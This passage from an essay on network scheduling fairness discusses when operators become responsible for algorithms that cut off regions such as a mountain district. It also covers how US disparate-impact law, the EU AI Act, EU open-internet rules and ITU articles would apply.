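The disagreement narrows once someone has shown the operator what its scheduler does. Suppose residents of a mountain district send the operator three weeks of outage records. Its engineers confirm that the scheduler drops the district whenever capacity falls by a fifth, but the managers leave the scheduler unchanged.

Once an organisation knows that its algorithm is unfair, the unfairness can no longer be just an accident. Philip and colleagues suggest that people should not judge an organisation harshly when its algorithm turns out to be unfair, but might do so if it learns of the problem and fails to fix it. They contrast Google's response with that of Mega, a file-sharing service. In their group's experiments, Mega left some competing services with less than a fifth of their fair share of a link, partly because it used several connections to transfer one file,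 a tactic long known to affect other users. Mega had not fixed the problem when they wrote the paper.

Winner reaches a similar conclusion about buses, buildings and pavements that excluded disabled people from public life. He attributes these designs mostly to long neglect rather than active intention, but writes that justice clearly required a remedy once disabled Americans had raised the issue in the 1970s.

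On the view that the objective is a political choice, the operator was already responsible before the residents complained, and the complaint adds a duty to reconsider. Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as feedback that challenges the basis on which people had accepted a system's design. An operator that closes the complaint because the network met its availability target has ignored that challenge, since the target is part of what the residents object to.

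If incentives are to blame, the managers' knowing about the problem changes less. They may be right that they would lose customers if they set a minimum for the district. But they could still publish the problem, tell the district when to expect outages, or ask a regulator to impose the same minimum on their competitors, so it is harder to blame competition if they leave the scheduler unchanged and say nothing.

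On all three explanations, responsibility increases with knowledge. But the operator doesn't always have to restore the district's service, because in a severe shortage that could cut off a larger district or a hospital. The operator can then knowingly keep the allocation, but it has to defend the choice with reasons and can't attribute it to the software.

Making responsibility depend on knowledge rewards operators for not looking. An operator that never breaks down its figures by region can always say it didn't know. Philip and colleagues therefore ask whether an operator could be negligent for failing to test how its software affects others, even if it didn't expect the resulting harm. The mountain district's operator could have found the problem with a simple test under shortage, so it should have known before the residents wrote.

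They also propose a way for an operator to show that it has taken care. The operator would state the level of fairness it aims for and a minimum below which it will make repairs, test regularly against both, and keep the results. For example, it might promise that competing traffic will get at least 25% of its fair share and that it will fix any reproducible violation within 180 days. That is too long for a district with no other connection, but an operator could set a shorter deadline for a complete loss of service. Reward Reports, which record changes to an objective, could show when the operator learned of the problem.

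### The default is also a rule

Some operators could reply that they never chose an objective and only kept the default setting. On internet links, that default is usually to forward data in the order it arrives. Philip and colleagues explain that most internet providers do this and do little to control how users share a congested link.

Such a link gives no one explicit priority, but whoever sends the most gets the most capacity. Suppose it can carry 10 packets a second, and one application sends 20 while another sends 5. If the link drops the excess at random, about 8 of the first application's packets get through and about 2 of the second's. If the link shared its capacity equally, each would get 5 through, and the second application would lose nothing. That application might be someone's video call, which fails at 2 packets a second but works at 5.

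Sending software can slow down to avoid this, and much of it does. The provider has then left the allocation to the companies that write the software, and they can gain by being less considerate. For example, if every connection gets an equal share, a service that opens nine connections gets 90% of a link it shares with a user who has one.

Providers can use routers that enforce equal sharing instead of first come, first served. Philip and colleagues ask whether companies such as AT&T or Verizon should install equal sharing everywhere. A provider that could do so but keeps first come, first served has therefore chosen that rule, even if nobody there discussed it.

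The default might still be the better rule, because it is simple and doesn't require the provider to judge whose traffic matters more. In the overloaded queue discussed earlier, first come, first served lost more customers than shortest-first, but it didn't always lose the same kind. A provider that keeps the default still has to justify it, and could do so on these grounds.

### What American law requires without intent

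American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. A scheduler that nobody designed to exclude anyone could produce only the second. For broadband, the most relevant law is Section 60506 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. In it, Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write rules that facilitate equal access and prevent discrimination based on income level, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The list does not include geography, so residents of a cut-off region would also have to show that their exclusion was connected to one of those characteristics.

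In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule that covered unequal effects as well as intent. It allowed providers to justify a practice by showing genuine technical or economic limits. Under that rule, an operator whose scheduler cut off a mostly poor district would have had to show that serving it was not feasible, even if the software had no income data.

Supporters of the rule had told the FCC about Hope Village, a mostly Black neighbourhood in Detroit that lost internet service for 45 days during the pandemic lockdowns, according to Community Networks' *Another Blow to Digital Equity*. The FCC never used the rule against anyone, and on 6 May 2026 a federal appeals court struck it down in *Minnesota Telecom Alliance v. Federal Communications Commission*.

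The court found that the FCC had no authority under Section 60506 to prohibit unintentional discrimination or to regulate companies only loosely connected with providing broadband, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FCC's 2023 "Digital Discrimination" Rule* (2026). Sperry defends the decision in *The FCC's Digital-Discrimination Detour Hits a Dead End*. He argues that "based on" has long meant intentional discrimination in civil-rights law, and that the Supreme Court accepts liability for effects only where Congress has used language about results. He also warns that the rule would have discouraged investment by letting the FCC decide after the fact which ordinary business decisions were illegal.

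John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, disagrees. He argues that the law's structure shows Congress wanted to address the effects of long-standing discrimination. He says the FCC must now start again "with a tool that catches almost nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026). The court left the FCC with a duty to write new rules, including on penalties and how consumers can complain. Panellists at a Federalist Society webinar in July expected a much narrower rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules Poised for a Narrower Rewrite* (2026).

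Other parts of the federal government have also moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights rules for organisations that receive federal funds. People can still sue over disparate impact under employment and housing law, but those laws would rarely cover a bandwidth scheduler.

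A rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination might not apply to the mountain district's operator, even after the residents' complaint. Hellman discusses *Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case about a lifelong preference for veterans in Massachusetts civil service jobs. Almost 98% of veterans were men, so the state could hardly have missed the effect on women. But the Court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it "because of" that effect, not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* concerned a government's duties under the Constitution, but if a court applied the same test to the operator, managers who kept the scheduler for its throughput would have acted in spite of the harm. Knowing about the harm increases their moral responsibility, but it does not make the exclusion intentional under this test.

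### Why proxies trouble discrimination law

Lawyers might instead argue that the scheduler used a stand-in for race, as a bank can use zip codes. Hellman shows that whether this counts as proxy discrimination depends on what "because of" means in discrimination. If it refers to the decision-maker's own reasons, software almost never discriminates by proxy, because it has no reasons and a person would have to instruct it to find stand-ins. If it refers to causes, software can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it.

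Signal strength, which a scheduler uses to estimate how much airtime a user needs, gives different results under the theories that Hellman compares:

- On a statistical theory by Prince and Schwarcz, a trait is a proxy for race only if it would stop being useful for the prediction once one accounted for race. Signal strength would still predict airtime among people of the same race, so it isn't a proxy.
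- On a historical theory, it could be one if past discrimination explains why a group lives where signals are weak.
- On the theory behind *Feeney*, it is one only if someone chose it in order to exclude the group.
- On Hellman's own theory, race must be among the causes of the outcome, and the trait must also carry a similar social meaning to race. She thinks zip codes plausibly qualify in lending because of their history. Signal strength probably doesn't, since few people would take a weak signal as an insult.

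Banning use of the trait wouldn't solve the problem either. Hellman points out that a learning system that can't use one stand-in will find others that are almost as good. A scheduler that can't use signal strength, for example, could learn from how often a terminal has to resend data.

An operator that tries to help a particular group may face legal risk. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum from Attorney General Pam Bondi to organisations that receive federal funds. According to the memorandum, neutral criteria, including "geographic targeting", are illegal if an organisation uses them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics. A federally funded operator that gave a district extra airtime because most of its residents were Black might therefore face more legal risk than one that had never checked who lived there. A minimum amount of airtime for every region,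 set with no racial purpose, would probably be safer.

### What European rules cover

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Many schedulers may fall outside this category. The Act's introductory text describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A satellite network can't function without something to assign its beams, so its ordinary scheduler would probably not count. Software that sheds load to keep a power grid from collapsing is more closely tied to safety, but a grid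 operator could argue that it too is part of running the grid.

If a scheduler counted as high-risk, its provider would have to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The provider would then struggle to justify never testing what happens to emergency calls in a region that loses service. The Act also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and lets people demand an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. Both provisions could help the residents, but neither applies to critical infrastructure. With its focus on safety, the Act therefore applies more readily to a cut-off that endangers people than to one that only treats them unequally.

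The EU's 2015 open-internet regulation applies whether or not an operator uses AI. Internet providers must treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it. They may use reasonable measures to manage traffic if these are transparent, proportionate and not commercially motivated. During exceptional or temporary congestion they may go further, but they must still treat equivalent categories of traffic equally.

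An operator that cut off a region to save bandwidth for better-paying customers would struggle to meet these conditions. One whose scheduler responded only to signal strength would have a better defence. Under guidelines from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, equal treatment doesn't mean equal performance. Packets normally count as equally treated if the network processes them regardless of sender, receiver, content or application. First come, first served passes this test, although it can leave one user with far less than another.

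National regulators can also set minimum requirements for service quality. If a measuring tool certified by the regulator shows that a connection is regularly much worse than the contract promises, customers can claim the usual remedies for breach of contract without having to prove that the operator meant to exclude them. This may be the most practical option for the mountain district's residents if they live in the EU, though it depends on what the operator promised them and whether the regulator has certified a tool.

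### When no government has suspended the service

International telecommunication law deals mainly with governments. Article 35 of the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, lets a member state suspend international service, entirely or in part, if it immediately notifies the other members through the agency's Secretary-General.

If a government told an operator to cut off a border region's international connections, Article 35 would require the government to send such a notice. If a scheduler cut off the same region on its own, no notice would be required, because no state would have suspended anything. The same would be true if a company's chief executive gave the order without a government's involvement, as Reuters reported of Starlink in Ukraine. The requirement therefore depends on whether a government made the decision, not on whether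 the cut-off was deliberate.

Article 40 applies more directly to scheduling because it requires international telecommunication services to give absolute priority to communications about safety of life. A scheduler that dropped a region's distress calls along with its video streams would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, whatever its objective. But states have to apply the requirement to operators through licences and national law, and under Article 36 states accept no responsibility to users for damages. A resident whose emergency call failed would have to seek compensation from the operator under national law.
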